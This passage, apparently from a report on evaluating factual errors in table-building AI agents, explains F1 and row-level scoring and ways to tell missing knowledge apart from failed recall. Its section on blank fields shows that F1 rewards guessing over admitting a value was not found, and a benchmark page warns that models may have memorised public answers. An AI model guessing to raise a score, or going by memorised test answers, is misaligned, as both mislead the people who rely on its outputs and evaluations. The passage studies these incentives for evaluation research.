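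The main results of *Ko-WideSearch* use no judge. To see what strict text matching had missed, Jeong had GPT-5.4-mini review the names, places and free text that the program had rejected. It accepted 35% of the rejected cells from GPT-5.5 as variants, such as a different transliteration of the same name, but only 9% of those from K-EXAONE, a much weaker Korean model. Strict matching therefore overstates false facts most for the strongest models. The review raised the share of fully correct rows by less, between 0.8 and 4.9 points for the nine models with published figures. It could not lower any scores, because the judge did not review cells that the program had accepted.

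### From verdicts to scores

Precision is the share of what the agent wrote that is correct. Recall is the share of the reference that the agent got right. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high. If the agent wrote a cells, the reference has r cells, and c of the agent's cells are correct, then

precision = c / a, recall = c / r, F1 = 2c / (a + r).

Row-level scores use the same formulas as these item-level scores but count rows, and a row is correct only if every cell in it is correct. Whole-table success requires every cell to be correct, with no missing or extra rows.

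OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a results page from a company that gives developers access to many models, includes a small real example. The task was to list six clinics around Fresno, California, with their county, address, phone number and Saturday hours. The agent found three clinics and got 14 of its 15 cells right. The reference has 30 cells, so precision is 93.3%, recall is 46.7% and F1 is 62.2%. Two of the agent's three rows were fully correct, which makes the row-level F1 44.4%, and the table as a whole failed. Nearly all of the loss comes from missing rows. Precision is therefore the better starting point for finding invented facts, because missing rows lower recall without making anything in the table false.

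Row-level F1 depends on where the errors fall as well as how many there are. If an agent fills in a table of 5 rows and 6 columns with the right entities but gets one cell wrong in every row, 25 of the 30 cells are correct. Item-level precision, recall and F1 are then all 83.3%, but row-level F1 is zero because no row is fully correct. If all five errors were in the same row, item-level F1 would still be 83.3%, but row-level F1 would be 80%.

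Now suppose all five errors are in the height column. The item and row scores are the same as when the errors are scattered one to a row. Only separate column scores show the difference, with height at zero and every other column at 100%. A single cause, such as heights given in feet, then seems more likely than five separate inventions. Scoring each column separately also keeps the results for fact fields apart from those for derived fields.

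All of these scores depend on comparing cells within their own rows. If a program instead pooled every value in the agent's table and checked the pool against the reference, an agent that swapped the heights of Everest (8,849 metres) and K2 (8,611 metres) would still score 100%, because both numbers occur in the reference. Wong and colleagues define item-level F1 on the "multiset" of cells, a collection in which repeated values count separately. Taken literally, that definition would allow this mistake, but their program avoids it by comparing cells only within matched rows.

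In the one wrong cell of the Fresno table, the agent gave a clinic called Family First the Saturday hours 8:00 to 4:30. The reference lists those hours for the Fulton Street clinic, the only one it shows as open on Saturdays. A program that checked only whether the value appeared somewhere in the column would have accepted it.

Key columns can also inflate an item-level score. The 14 correct cells include the clinics' names, which the program had already used to match the rows. In a table with only a name and a height for each mountain, an agent that found every mountain and invented every height would score 50%.

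A separate score for finding the right entities solves this, but score names differ between benchmarks. *DeepWideSearch* (Lan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses "column F1" for the key columns alone. Jeong calls that score "item F1" and uses "column F1" for the remaining cells of matched rows.

| What the score counts | Wong and colleagues | Lan and colleagues | Jeong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entities found | No separate score | Column F1 | Item F1 |
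| Correct cells | Item F1 | Item F1 | Column F1, in matched rows only |
| Fully correct rows | Row F1 | Row F1 | Row F1 |
| Perfect tables | Success rate | Success rate | Table success |

An item F1 of 90% can therefore mean that an agent filled in most cells correctly, or only that it found most of the entities.

### What table-building benchmarks have found

Cell-level scores on WideSearch have risen quickly. In 2025, the system with the highest success rate, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3, completed 5.1% of tables and had an item-level F1 of 57.3%. Wong and colleagues had ten people work alone on two tasks each. They completed 20% of the tables, with an F1 of 82.4%. In February 2026, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model, reports an F1 of 72.8% for a single agent and 79.0% for a team. By August, the best run on OpenRouter's page, using GPT-5.6 Sol with up to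 25 rounds of search, had reached an F1 of 84.0% and completed 21 of 100 tables.

That is close to the human result on both measures, though the people did only 20 tasks. OpenRouter also warns that the questions are public, so models may have memorised some answers.

Cell scores and table scores can rank models differently. Claude Opus 5 completed 20.2% of tables, almost as many as GPT-5.6 Sol with the same search service and budget, but its item-level F1 was only 68.2%. One possible reason is that an empty or unreadable table scores zero. In *Ko-WideSearch*, the Korean model Solar-Open-2-preview produced a readable table only 62.7% of the time and sometimes wrote its findings as prose. A zero for such an answer does not show whether its facts were true, so evaluators should count unreadable outputs separately.

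F1 can also rise without the agent's statements becoming much more accurate. *SearchOS-V1* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares a team of agents with ReAct, a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. Item-level F1 on WideSearch was 80.3% for the team and 72.9% for ReAct. Recall was 79.7% against 70.2%, but precision was 83.9% against 82.9%. Nearly all of the gain came from filling in more of the table. About one in six of the cells each system wrote were wrong. Both results are the best of three runs, so an average run would score lower.

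Jeong's separate scores show where agents lose accuracy. GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 92.8% for finding the entities, 74.3% for the other cells in matched rows and 53.7% for complete rows. Only 19.3% of its tables were perfect. Claude Opus 4.7 found essentially the right set of rows in 82% of tasks, but most of those tables still had at least one wrong cell (66% of all tasks). Row-level F1 was about the same for tables with 8 to 15 rows as for those with more than 30, perhaps because many of the largest were sports seasons, which an agent can list systematically. Tables were harder when they had more columns or when their keys combined two columns. One task with a two-column key asks for the elected head of each of 17 provinces in two elections, which makes 34 rows.

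*DeepWideSearch* adds a difficulty because each of its 220 tasks requires the agent to identify an entity from clues before it can fill in the table. The best agent completed 2.39% of the tables on average. Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 45.3% for identifying the entities, 32.1% for cells and 15.4% for complete rows. Errors made without search are more likely to come from parametric knowledge, but the cell score is low partly because the model failed to identify some entities.

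An evaluator can separate wrongly chosen entities from wrong details by measuring the accuracy of details only for entities that the agent identified correctly. *Table-as-Search* (Lan, Henry and colleagues, 2026) does this on 20 business tasks, such as finding 30 merchants that sell Adidas shoes in Spain and collecting their contact details. No complete list of such merchants exists, so four experts checked the results. They scored the choice of merchants with F1, then measured what share of the details was correct for the merchants that qualified. A wrong merchant therefore counts only as a wrong choice, and its phone number and email address do not count as further false facts.

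The second score can mislead on its own. When Lan and colleagues replaced the model that did the searching with a smaller one trained for the job, the accuracy of the details rose from 63.5% to 67.7%, but the score for finding merchants fell from 55.9% to 52.7%. The smaller model may have been better at reading contact pages, or it may have found merchants whose details were easier to look up. To tell which, an evaluator would have to compare the two systems on merchants that both had found.

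### How to score a blank field

In some WideSearch tasks, the agent is supposed to write "NA" if it can't find a value, but the scoring gives it little reason to. *Table-as-Search* describes an agent that had to list the winners of the TED Prize with the host city for each year. It gave Monterey for 2006 and wrote "NA" for 2005 and 2007. Monterey was also the right answer for those two years, so copying it from the neighbouring row would have added two correct cells. Guessing Monterey for 2009 would have been wrong, because the host city was Long Beach, but a wrong city scores no worse than "NA" if the program marks both as wrong.

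F1 rewards guessing even if the program doesn't count blanks as cells the agent wrote. Filling one more cell with a guess that is right with probability p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises the expected F1 whenever p is greater than half the current F1, which is c / (a + r). An agent with an F1 of 80% therefore gains from any guess with more than a 40% chance of being right. If the program does count blanks, any chance above zero is enough.

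The alternative is to deduct points for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an agent must fill in 100 fact fields and gets 70 of them right without guessing. If it guesses the other 30, it gets half of them right. The table below compares guessing those 30 fields with leaving them blank. The penalty is three points per wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 75%.

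| | Right | Wrong | Blank | F1, leaving out blanks | Points, with a penalty of three | Wrong as a share of all fields not right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Guesses | 85 | 15 | 0 | 85% | 40 | 100% |
| Leaves blanks | 70 | 0 | 30 | 82.4% | 70 | 0% |

The agent that stated 15 false facts scores higher on F1, but the agent that stated none scores higher with the penalty. Which score is more suitable depends on how the table will be used. Someone who will check every cell anyway may prefer 15 more correct values, but someone who will act on the table without checking it may not.

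Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports the measure in the last column for AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge, and calls it the hallucination rate. It is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of those it doesn't get right, rather than out of all questions. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers 10 of the other 20 wrongly has a rate of 50%. One that gets 30 right and answers 14 of the other 70 wrongly has a rate of only 20%, although it gives more false answers. The rate therefore needs to appear beside the number of right answers.

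A blank can also be a correct answer. In the Fresno table, the agent wrote "Not available" for one clinic's Saturday hours, and the scoring accepted this because the reference lists no Saturday opening there. The agent may have meant that the clinic was closed, or only that it had found no hours. Jeong leaves cells out of the scoring when the reference records that no value exists, which avoids the ambiguity but lets an agent invent a value there without penalty. A schema can instead require "none" when no value exists and "not found" when the search failed. The evaluator can then mark "none" as true or false, treat "not found" as a blank, and keep both separate from fields that the store does not cover.

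## When a remembered value is wrong, did the model lack the fact?

When a model in a closed-book test gives K2's height as 8,511 metres, the error comes from the model itself, not from a bad web page or a copying mistake. The model may never have learned the right height, or it may have learned it and failed to produce it in that table. The store returns a contradiction in both cases, but the repairs differ. A missing fact has to come from more training or from a document, whereas a better question or more working before the answer may be enough if the model can sometimes produce the fact.

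### Tables written from memory

In *RelationalFactQA*, Satriani, Veltri and colleagues (2025) asked nine models, without search or other tools, 696 questions whose answers are tables, on topics such as Nobel laureates, airports and chemical elements. The average answer has 27 rows and 5.3 columns. The best model, GPT-4.1, got 24.7% of the expected rows fully right, although its F1 for single cells, pooled without regard to rows, was 65.4%.

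These scores measure more than memory, because most of the questions set a condition and the model has to decide which rows meet it. The average of GPT-4.1's cell and row scores was 0.845 on the ten questions with no condition and 0.390 on those with a numerical condition. Ten questions is a small sample, and they may be easier in other ways, but a wrong set of rows can come from a misapplied condition as well as from a false value.

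One case in the paper suggests that a model can have a fact and still get it wrong in a table. When the model listed US counties with their states and areas, it gave Maricopa County in Arizona an area of 8,500 square miles. When the researchers asked only for Maricopa's area, it gave the correct figure of 9,224. The benchmark's own scoring would not have caught this error because it accepts any number within 10% of the reference, and 8,500 is 7.8% too low.

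The model listed counties and states almost perfectly, but when the request also included areas, it returned only 51 of the 3,246 expected rows. Forty of the 51 had a wrong area, and three had an invented pairing of county and state. The other 3,195 rows were missing, which doesn't show whether the model knew those areas.

To measure the effect of a table's width, Satriani and colleagues asked for the 23 players in Italy's squad at the 2016 European football championship. They added columns for goals, yellow cards and other details, but scored only the surnames. GPT-4.1's F1 for surnames fell from 1.0 with one column to 0.516 with 53. In the paper's introduction, they instead report a fall from 1.0 to 0.2 between one and fifty columns, and say that a column's position made no difference. But in their detailed experiments with a 30-column table, surnames were most accurate in the first column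 and less accurate towards the middle. GPT-4.1 did not lack the surnames, because it listed them all when asked for nothing else.

If width were the only problem, asking for one cell at a time should solve it. Berkovitch, Glickman and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Generating Tables from the Parametric Knowledge of Language Models*, using 100 Wikipedia tables from their benchmark WikiTabGen, with an average of 453 cells each. In one method, the model wrote the whole table at once. In the other two, it listed the keys first, then filled in one row or one cell per request. The table below gives the F1 for cells outside the key columns.

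| Model | Whole table | Row by row | Cell by cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.3% | 15.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 16.8% | 16.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.0% | 14.3% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 19.8% | 15.9% | 12.3% |

All four models did worse cell by cell than row by row, even though both methods used essentially the same keys. Llama 3.1 405B did much worse cell by cell than when it wrote the whole table. The other values in a row may help a model recall the one it needs. The Maricopa case doesn't generalise, because isolating a fact removes distractions but can also remove useful context.

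Wrong keys account for part of these low scores. But when Berkovitch and colleagues supplied the correct keys, Llama 3.1 405B's row-by-row F1 for the remaining cells reached only 30.9%.

The models in both studies date from the first half of 2025 or earlier. *REAP* (2026), an entry in a shared task on building a knowledge base from models' memory, reports a similar weakness. Models that had to recall facts and write them in a strict data format in a single pass struggled most with long lists and exact quantities such as areas. Splitting the work into two stages, with written reasoning, improved the results of all three models tested. These included Gemma 2 9B and a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems. Questions about single facts provide better evidence about models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

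### Asking for the fact alone

After finding a contradiction, the evaluator can ask the same model for that fact on its own. For K2, the evaluator opens a new conversation, with search and tools still switched off, and asks for the mountain's height in metres. The question should not mention the model's earlier answer or the true one. The evaluator repeats the question several times and in several wordings. A reversed question, such as which mountain is 8,611 metres high, needs a separate conversation because it contains the answer to the first.

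| Answers to the question alone | Most likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| 8,611 nearly every time | The model can recall the height but did not do so in the table |
| 8,611 some of the time | The model recalls the height unreliably |
| 8,511 nearly every time | The model has learned a false height |
| A different wrong height each time | The model lacks the height or can't reach it |

The last explanation is the hardest to establish. A model that recalls the height one time in five still has about a 17% chance (0.8⁸) of failing eight times in a row. After eight failures in eight tries, the 95% upper confidence limit on the recall rate is 31%. A hundred failures in a hundred tries would lower that limit to about 3%, but a different question might still elicit the height.

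Re-asking only the wrong cells can also mislead the evaluator. Suppose a model gets any height right 70% of the time, whether in a table or alone. In a table of 100 mountains, about 30 heights will be wrong. If the evaluator asks for those 30 again, about 21 of the new answers will be right, so the table will seem to have caused those errors even though it had no effect on accuracy. Re-asking the 70 correct heights would reveal this, because about 21 of those answers would be wrong. To find out whether a real table lowers accuracy, the evaluator has to re-ask a sample of the correct cells too, and have the model write the table several times. Satriani and colleagues reduced the role of chance by using the least random setting for each model, but they describe only one re-asked county in detail.

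The form of the question matters as well. A model that guesses on a yes-no question will be right half the time. *CLADE* (2026), which tests models on facts about drugs, uses a standard correction for this. If accuracy is a and the chance rate is c, the share of facts the model knows is

k = (a − c) / (1 − c).

In that study, a small Qwen model picked the right disease out of five for 25.1% of the facts that the drug's Wikipedia article did not name. Guessing would get 20% right, so correcting for it lowers the share to 6.4%. On yes-no questions, the same correction lowers an accuracy of 80% to 60%.

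A model is unlikely to guess a height correctly when the question is open, but open questions can understate what it knows. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) reports that restricting the answers Llama 3.1 8B could write raised its F1 from 20.8% to 33.0% on one set of questions. Some of that gain may come from names that match the reference better, and the restriction also makes guessing easier.

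### Stored but out of reach

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The researchers wrote ten questions for each fact and collected eight answers to each question.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers showed it the Wikipedia text leading up to that fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without writing out any reasoning. They counted the fact as "encoded" if most answers to either task were right. To test whether the model could recall the fact, they removed the Wikipedia text and asked four questions. For example, two asked where Oasis first played and two asked which band first played at the Boardwalk. They counted the fact as "known" only if most answers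 to each of the four questions were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11–12%. Smaller models more often lacked the fact altogether. Gemma 3 failed the encoding test for 85% of facts at one billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

When the strongest models got rare facts wrong, it was mainly because they failed to recall facts they had encoded. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it recalled 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones.

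Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests comparing questions worded like the Wikipedia text with more naturally worded ones, and found no significant differences. Direction mattered more, with GPT-5 recalling 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text but 74% when it reversed that order. An evaluator with a small budget for follow-up questions will probably learn more from reversing a question than from rewording it, although an average over thousands of facts can hide some that are sensitive to wording.

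The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions. A fact counted as encoded if the model passed either of two tests, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four recall tests. A model that had an independent 0.93 probability of passing each recall test would fail to "know" about a quarter of the facts. The Wikipedia text may also have helped a model guess an answer it had not stored, although the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from the context.

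When a strong model misstates a fact from an encyclopedia, such as the height of K2, it is therefore more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have lacked it. That reasoning does not apply to the Saturday hours of a clinic in Fresno, which may have appeared in the training text once or never. *CLADE* gives a rough idea of how much exposure matters. Qwen2.5-7B had 3.7 times higher odds of knowing which disease a drug was linked to if the drug's Wikipedia page named the disease exactly.

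### Known facts that a model does not use

A model can also recall every relevant fact and still choose wrongly. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both people, then adds a detail that rules one of them out, and the model must choose between them. For example, one description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the added detail is that the person never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model whether each man had received the prize.

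Claude Sonnet 4.6 with low reasoning effort chose the wrong scientist 699 times. In 424 of those cases (60.66%), it had answered both yes-no questions correctly. The table gives the results for all models and settings.

| Model and reasoning effort | Wrong choices | Share of wrong choices with both facts right | Error rate with both facts right | Error rate otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
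| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 60.66% | 18.99% | 39.74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 36.26% | 2.62% | 28.86% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.23% | 55.10% | 34.46% | 41.30% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.56% | 45.31% | 6.04% | 27.89% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 2.50% | 78.08% | 2.01% | 19.05% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 3.15% | 80.43% | 2.59% | 27.27% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 11.76% | 57.56% | 7.91% | 34.52% |
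| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 53.00% | 6.25% | 37.20% |

The share of wrong choices with both facts right is easy to misread. Gemini has the highest share because it got almost all the facts right. At high effort, it answered both yes-no questions correctly for 97.74% of all items, so few of its wrong choices could involve a wrong fact. The last two columns show that knowing the facts helped every model, though it helped DeepSeek without reasoning only a little.

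The researchers also asked each yes-no question only once, so a model could have answered correctly by luck. Suppose a model either knows a fact or tosses a coin. The share of errors in which it knew both facts is then the share with both answers right, minus the share with exactly one right, plus the share with neither right. This gives 60.66 − 38.05 + 1.29, or about 24%, for Claude at low effort, and about 61% for Gemini at high effort. For Claude at high effort, the result is negative, which is impossible for a share, so its wrong answers can't all have been coin tosses. Some may have come from firm false beliefs, or from a tendency to give the same answer to both questions. The true share for Claude at low effort could be well below 60.66%, but guessing is unlikely to explain most of Gemini's errors at high effort. However, Gemini made only 92 errors at that setting, and the researchers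 had used a Gemini model to write the questions.

Hu, Tong and colleagues attribute such errors to strong associations from training that override the deciding detail. They suggest that these associations are more specific than a simple preference for famous people, for example between a person and an award. A simple preference for fame doesn't fit their data, because the wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model had a lower error rate on those questions than on the rest. They did not look inside the models or measure how often the associations occurred in training.

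Because the answer is only a name, we can't tell from it whether such an error is a reasoning failure. A schema could require a separate field for whether each scientist received the prize. If the model writes that Einstein received it and still picks Einstein, the inference is wrong. If it writes that he did not, the output contains a false fact, even if the model answers correctly when asked only about his prize. Hu, Tong and colleagues found that supplying both scientists' profiles removed nearly all the errors, but this would help with either kind of error.

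In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 2,500 problems from a mathematical dataset to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. When the small model got an answer wrong, a larger model found the faulty step and decided whether it contradicted the earlier text or stated something false. If the step stated something false, the larger model rewrote the statement as a standalone question for the small model to answer.

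The small model solved 66.32% of the problems. In 22.76%, it made a factual error but answered correctly when asked about that fact separately, and in 3.80% it got the separate question wrong too. In the remaining 7.12%, it contradicted the context. So the model could correct about 86% of its factual errors when asked separately, or about 83% with a different judge model.

There are good reasons not to apply those percentages to a table of mountains. The problems were mathematical, so some of the "facts" may have been closer to calculations than to memories. The researchers also re-asked only the false statements, so some of the recovered answers may reflect chance variation between attempts. In a separate test, they added irrelevant conditions to maths problems, and the model's accuracy on a set of school problems fell from 89.69% to 75.13%. Extra context can therefore distract the model,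 but the test didn't measure how many of the original errors came from distraction.

Another approach is to design questions so that each one tests a single kind of failure. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, built 9,448 items around four types of error:

- Knowledge missing: the model lacks the information it needs.
- Knowledge error: the model has stored something false or outdated.
- Reasoning error: the model has the facts but combines them badly.
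- Instruction-following error: the model breaks an explicit requirement, such as a length limit.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the best overall score of the 24 models. Its error rates were 6.35% on the missing-knowledge items, 13.80% on knowledge errors, 19.68% on reasoning and 15.77% on instructions. Many of the missing-knowledge items concern invented entities, private information or recent news, and they test whether a model recognises that it lacks the information, so the 6.35% does not measure the share of facts that the model lacks.

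These rates describe a model's strengths and weaknesses, but they can't explain why a particular cell is wrong, because the category is a property of the item and doesn't depend on what the model does. A model might fail a knowledge-error item because it stored a false date, or because it stored the right date but could not recall it.

Separate scores are still useful for checking whether a fix works. When Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on worked solutions to school maths problems, its rate of mathematical reasoning errors fell from 95.0% to 89.1%, but its rate of knowledge errors rose from 43.2% to 67.0% and its rate of missing knowledge from 12.0% to 29.6%. Someone who attributed false heights to bad reasoning and trained the model this way might have made the table worse.

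### Does asking alone change the task?

One objection is that asking about K2 alone is a different task from asking for a table of fourteen mountains, so success on one reveals little about the other. The evidence partly supports this. In Calderon and colleagues' study, models produced many facts only after reading the text that surrounded those facts on Wikipedia. Extra details about K2 in a follow-up question may similarly prompt a memory that the table request did not.

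Yes-no and multiple-choice questions are even riskier, because they contain the answer. In the same study, most models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer themselves, but the models did no worse when they were shown the options. A model that recognises 8,611 as K2's height may still be unable to produce the number without seeing it.

Asking about a fact alone also changes how much reasoning it gets. A model that works for a minute on a whole table may spend only a few seconds on K2, but it can spend the full minute on K2 when asked about nothing else. The evaluator can test for this by asking the question with reasoning switched on and off. To separate the other influences, the evaluator can compare three requests: K2's height alone, the whole table again, and K2's height after showing the model the other cells it wrote. If the model gets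 K2 right in most new tables, the original error was probably a slip. If it gets K2 right alone but wrong after seeing its other cells, those cells are probably misleading it.

In the WikiTabGen results, models did better when they filled in a whole row than when they were asked for values in isolation, so asking in isolation can hide knowledge as well as reveal it. A wrong answer in isolation is therefore not enough to conclude that the model lacks the fact, particularly if the same model sometimes writes it correctly in a table.

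The objection is weaker when the follow-up succeeds. If a model repeatedly answers 8,611 to a plain, open question, it doesn't lack the height. The 8,511 in the table is still a parametric hallucination, not a reasoning failure, but the follow-up narrows down its cause.

### How reasoning affects recall

Reasoning can help a model recall a fact like K2's height, even though there is nothing to work out. Calderon and colleagues found that it recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5–20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps models find what they have stored. Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones.

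*Thinking to Recall* examined why reasoning helps Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts. The researchers replaced the model's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This meaningless filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. A single copy of the phrase helped less, so the extra computation itself seems to help. On the first set, the benefit declined once the filler was longer than about 2,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes.

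The content of the reasoning helped as well. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with reasoning off, the model named Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly named Birendra. The researchers then removed the answer from the list and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning off. It answered correctly again, but failed when they replaced the facts with filler of the same length. A list of nine predecessors may make the tenth king easier to infer as well as to remember, so this question does not cleanly separate recall from inference. Across both question sets, though, real facts helped considerably more than filler.

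Recalled facts can also be false. On the first set, reasoning that contained only true facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% when at least one fact was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions could cause much of this gap by producing both false facts and wrong answers. The gap was smaller among attempts at the same question. When the researchers plotted each question's success rate with false facts against its rate without them, the fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference.

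An evaluator can use the same information to choose between attempts. In a simulation, keeping only the attempts that recalled facts and got all of them right raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the first set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the second. The check needed web search, so an agent working from memory could not have made this selection itself.

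## Does giving the agent the right facts remove the error?

An agent that writes 8,511 metres for K2 and 338 for the difference from Everest has subtracted correctly from a false height. That doesn't prove it would have written 238 if it had known the true height. An evaluator can test this by running the same task again with both correct heights in the prompt. If the difference is now right, the false height probably caused the error. If it is still wrong, not knowing the height can't be the whole explanation.

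The second run needs a session that shares no files or memory with the first, so that the store stays hidden in the main test. The evaluator copies into the prompt only the heights that the derived field depends on, not their difference. The model, instructions, tools and time limit stay the same. Only the first run provides evidence about whether the agent knows the heights, because the second supplies them.

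### Calculating the repaired part

Let e₀ be the error rate for the derived field without the facts and e₁ the rate with them. Supplying the facts lowers the error rate by e₀ − e₁, which removes a share (e₀ − e₁)/e₀ of the errors. If the height difference is wrong in 40 of 100 tables without the heights and in 10 of 100 with them, supplying the heights lowers the error rate by 30 percentage points and removes 75% of the errors.

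These totals can hide changes in both directions. For example, 33 tables may have gone from wrong to right and 3 from right to wrong. In that case, 7 of the 10 errors in the second run were also in the first, and 3 are new. An evaluator should report the number of changes in each direction as well as the drop in errors.

Some errors also disappear on a second attempt without help, and Chen, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *ChemExplain*. Their benchmark asks which visible feature of a molecule or reaction best explains a chemical effect. They read GPT-5.4's reasoning traces for 140 wrong answers and sorted the errors into misread images, missing chemical knowledge, and wrong attribution, where the model had the structure and the chemistry right but chose the wrong feature as the explanation. They then reran the questions with and without expert-checked text, three times per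 condition, and took the majority answer. The table shows how many of the original errors became right answers.

| Type of error | Errors | Plain rerun | With structure described | With chemical knowledge | With both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misread image | 10 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Missing knowledge | 30 | 5 | 7 | 21 | 23 |
| Wrong attribution | 100 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 19 |

Giving the model both texts corrected 51 of the 140 errors, but the plain rerun corrected 21, so the texts account for about 30 corrections, or roughly a fifth of the errors. The texts did little harm to answers that were already right. On 100 questions that the model had originally answered correctly, accuracy was 97% with both texts and 96% on the plain rerun.

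The experiment also tests the error labels. Most errors that the researchers had blamed on missing knowledge went away once the agent had that knowledge, while most attribution errors remained. An evaluator can make the same prediction from a field check. If the agent got a difference of 338 from a false height of 8,511, giving it the true heights should change the answer to 238. If it wrote 338 beside two correct heights, giving it those heights should be no more likely to change the answer than a plain rerun. If the second run doesn't match the prediction, the original diagnosis is doubtful.

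### Tasks that depend on private rules

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) report the most extreme result in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*. They paired each of fifteen office and technical tasks with a short document of private conventions, reference tables and small software routines. One task is to calculate a product's cost from its parts. In its document, overhead is 12% and compounds at every level of assembly, a part with no listed price costs 0.00, and a circular reference gets the value −1.00.

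Claude Opus 4.8, running in the agent program Claude Code, attempted every task five times with the document and five times without it. Both sets of runs used byte-for-byte identical instructions. These mentioned only an established in-house specification and told the agent to use common conventions if it found none, so that it would still answer without the document. A program checked every output.

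The agent passed 51 of 75 trials (68.0%) with the document and none without it. With the document, it passed eight tasks on all five attempts and failed three on all five, and those three account for 15 of the 24 failures. Five attempts is a small number for judging any single task. A task with no passes in five could have a true pass rate as high as 43%, by the 95% interval that Tian and colleagues report.

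The comparison depends on the private rules appearing nowhere else. A leak audit checks this by scanning the instructions and data files for the private values and for any mention of the document. Tian and colleagues have audit scripts for only nine of the fifteen tasks, and they acknowledge that a scan can miss a paraphrase. The 0% result is some evidence against a leak, but an agent that found only one leaked rule would presumably still have failed.

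For the costing task, they also tried a document of nearly the same length and structure with three wrong rules, including an overhead rate of 15%. The agent passed none of five trials with this document and all five with the correct one, so having a document of the right kind wasn't enough on this task. The pass rate doesn't show whether the agent followed the wrong rules or ignored them, but recomputing the costs at 15% and comparing them with the agent's output would.

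Failure without the document was almost certain by design. No amount of skill or general knowledge could tell an agent that this company adds 12% and not 10%. The 0% therefore shows that the rules were hard to guess, and reveals very little about what the model knows of cost accounting. K2's height is different because the model may well have learned it. (Some of the documents contain algorithms instead of arbitrary choices, and a capable agent could in principle work those out.)

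Documents containing real expertise have a smaller effect. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SkillsBench*, tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks, with and without written guidance from specialists. The guidance raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% and repaired an average of 25.5% of failures. These figures probably overstate the usual benefit, because the researchers rejected candidate tasks on which the guidance made no measurable difference. *Evolving to Match Capabilities* (2026), which ran 607 tasks from SkillsBench and other collections, found only a small average gain for every model. The share of errors that facts repair therefore depends on the chosen tasks as much as on the agent.

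### What remains when the agent has the facts

The remaining errors can have causes other than bad reasoning, as a second experiment by Tian and colleagues shows. Qwen3.6-Plus, running in a different agent program, had the document for every task but passed only 17 of 75 trials. It failed all five attempts at the costing task and all five at a task on scoring the risk in contract clauses.

The researchers then tested Qwen in ordinary conversation, without the agent program. They gave it the document and asked it to recite the private rules, then gave it the task's data and asked for the final output. In ten conversations for each of the two tasks, it got every rule and every output right. Missing knowledge and inability to do the calculation therefore can't explain the earlier failures. Trouble finding files, using tools or writing the output in the required format is a more likely cause.

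The conversations were easier in other ways too. The contract task used a subset of five contracts, and reciting the rules first may have helped. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that making GPT-4o recite the relevant evidence before solving a problem raised its score on a long-text benchmark by up to 4%.

Some of the remaining errors are missing answers. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (2025) gave models the right evidence for 815 questions about company records. DeepSeek-R1 scored zero on 108 of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71. The researchers examined 50 of these failures for each model and found flawed reasoning in 24 of DeepSeek's and 32 of Gemini's. In another 15, DeepSeek gave no answer. It either used up its output limit on reasoning or replied that it couldn't answer.

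The evaluator can classify many of the remaining errors by running the field check on the second run too. If the agent gives the wrong value for a height that was in its prompt, it either copied the value incorrectly or did not accept it. If it gives both heights correctly but the difference between them is still wrong, the evidence for a reasoning failure is much stronger.

### What else the added text changes

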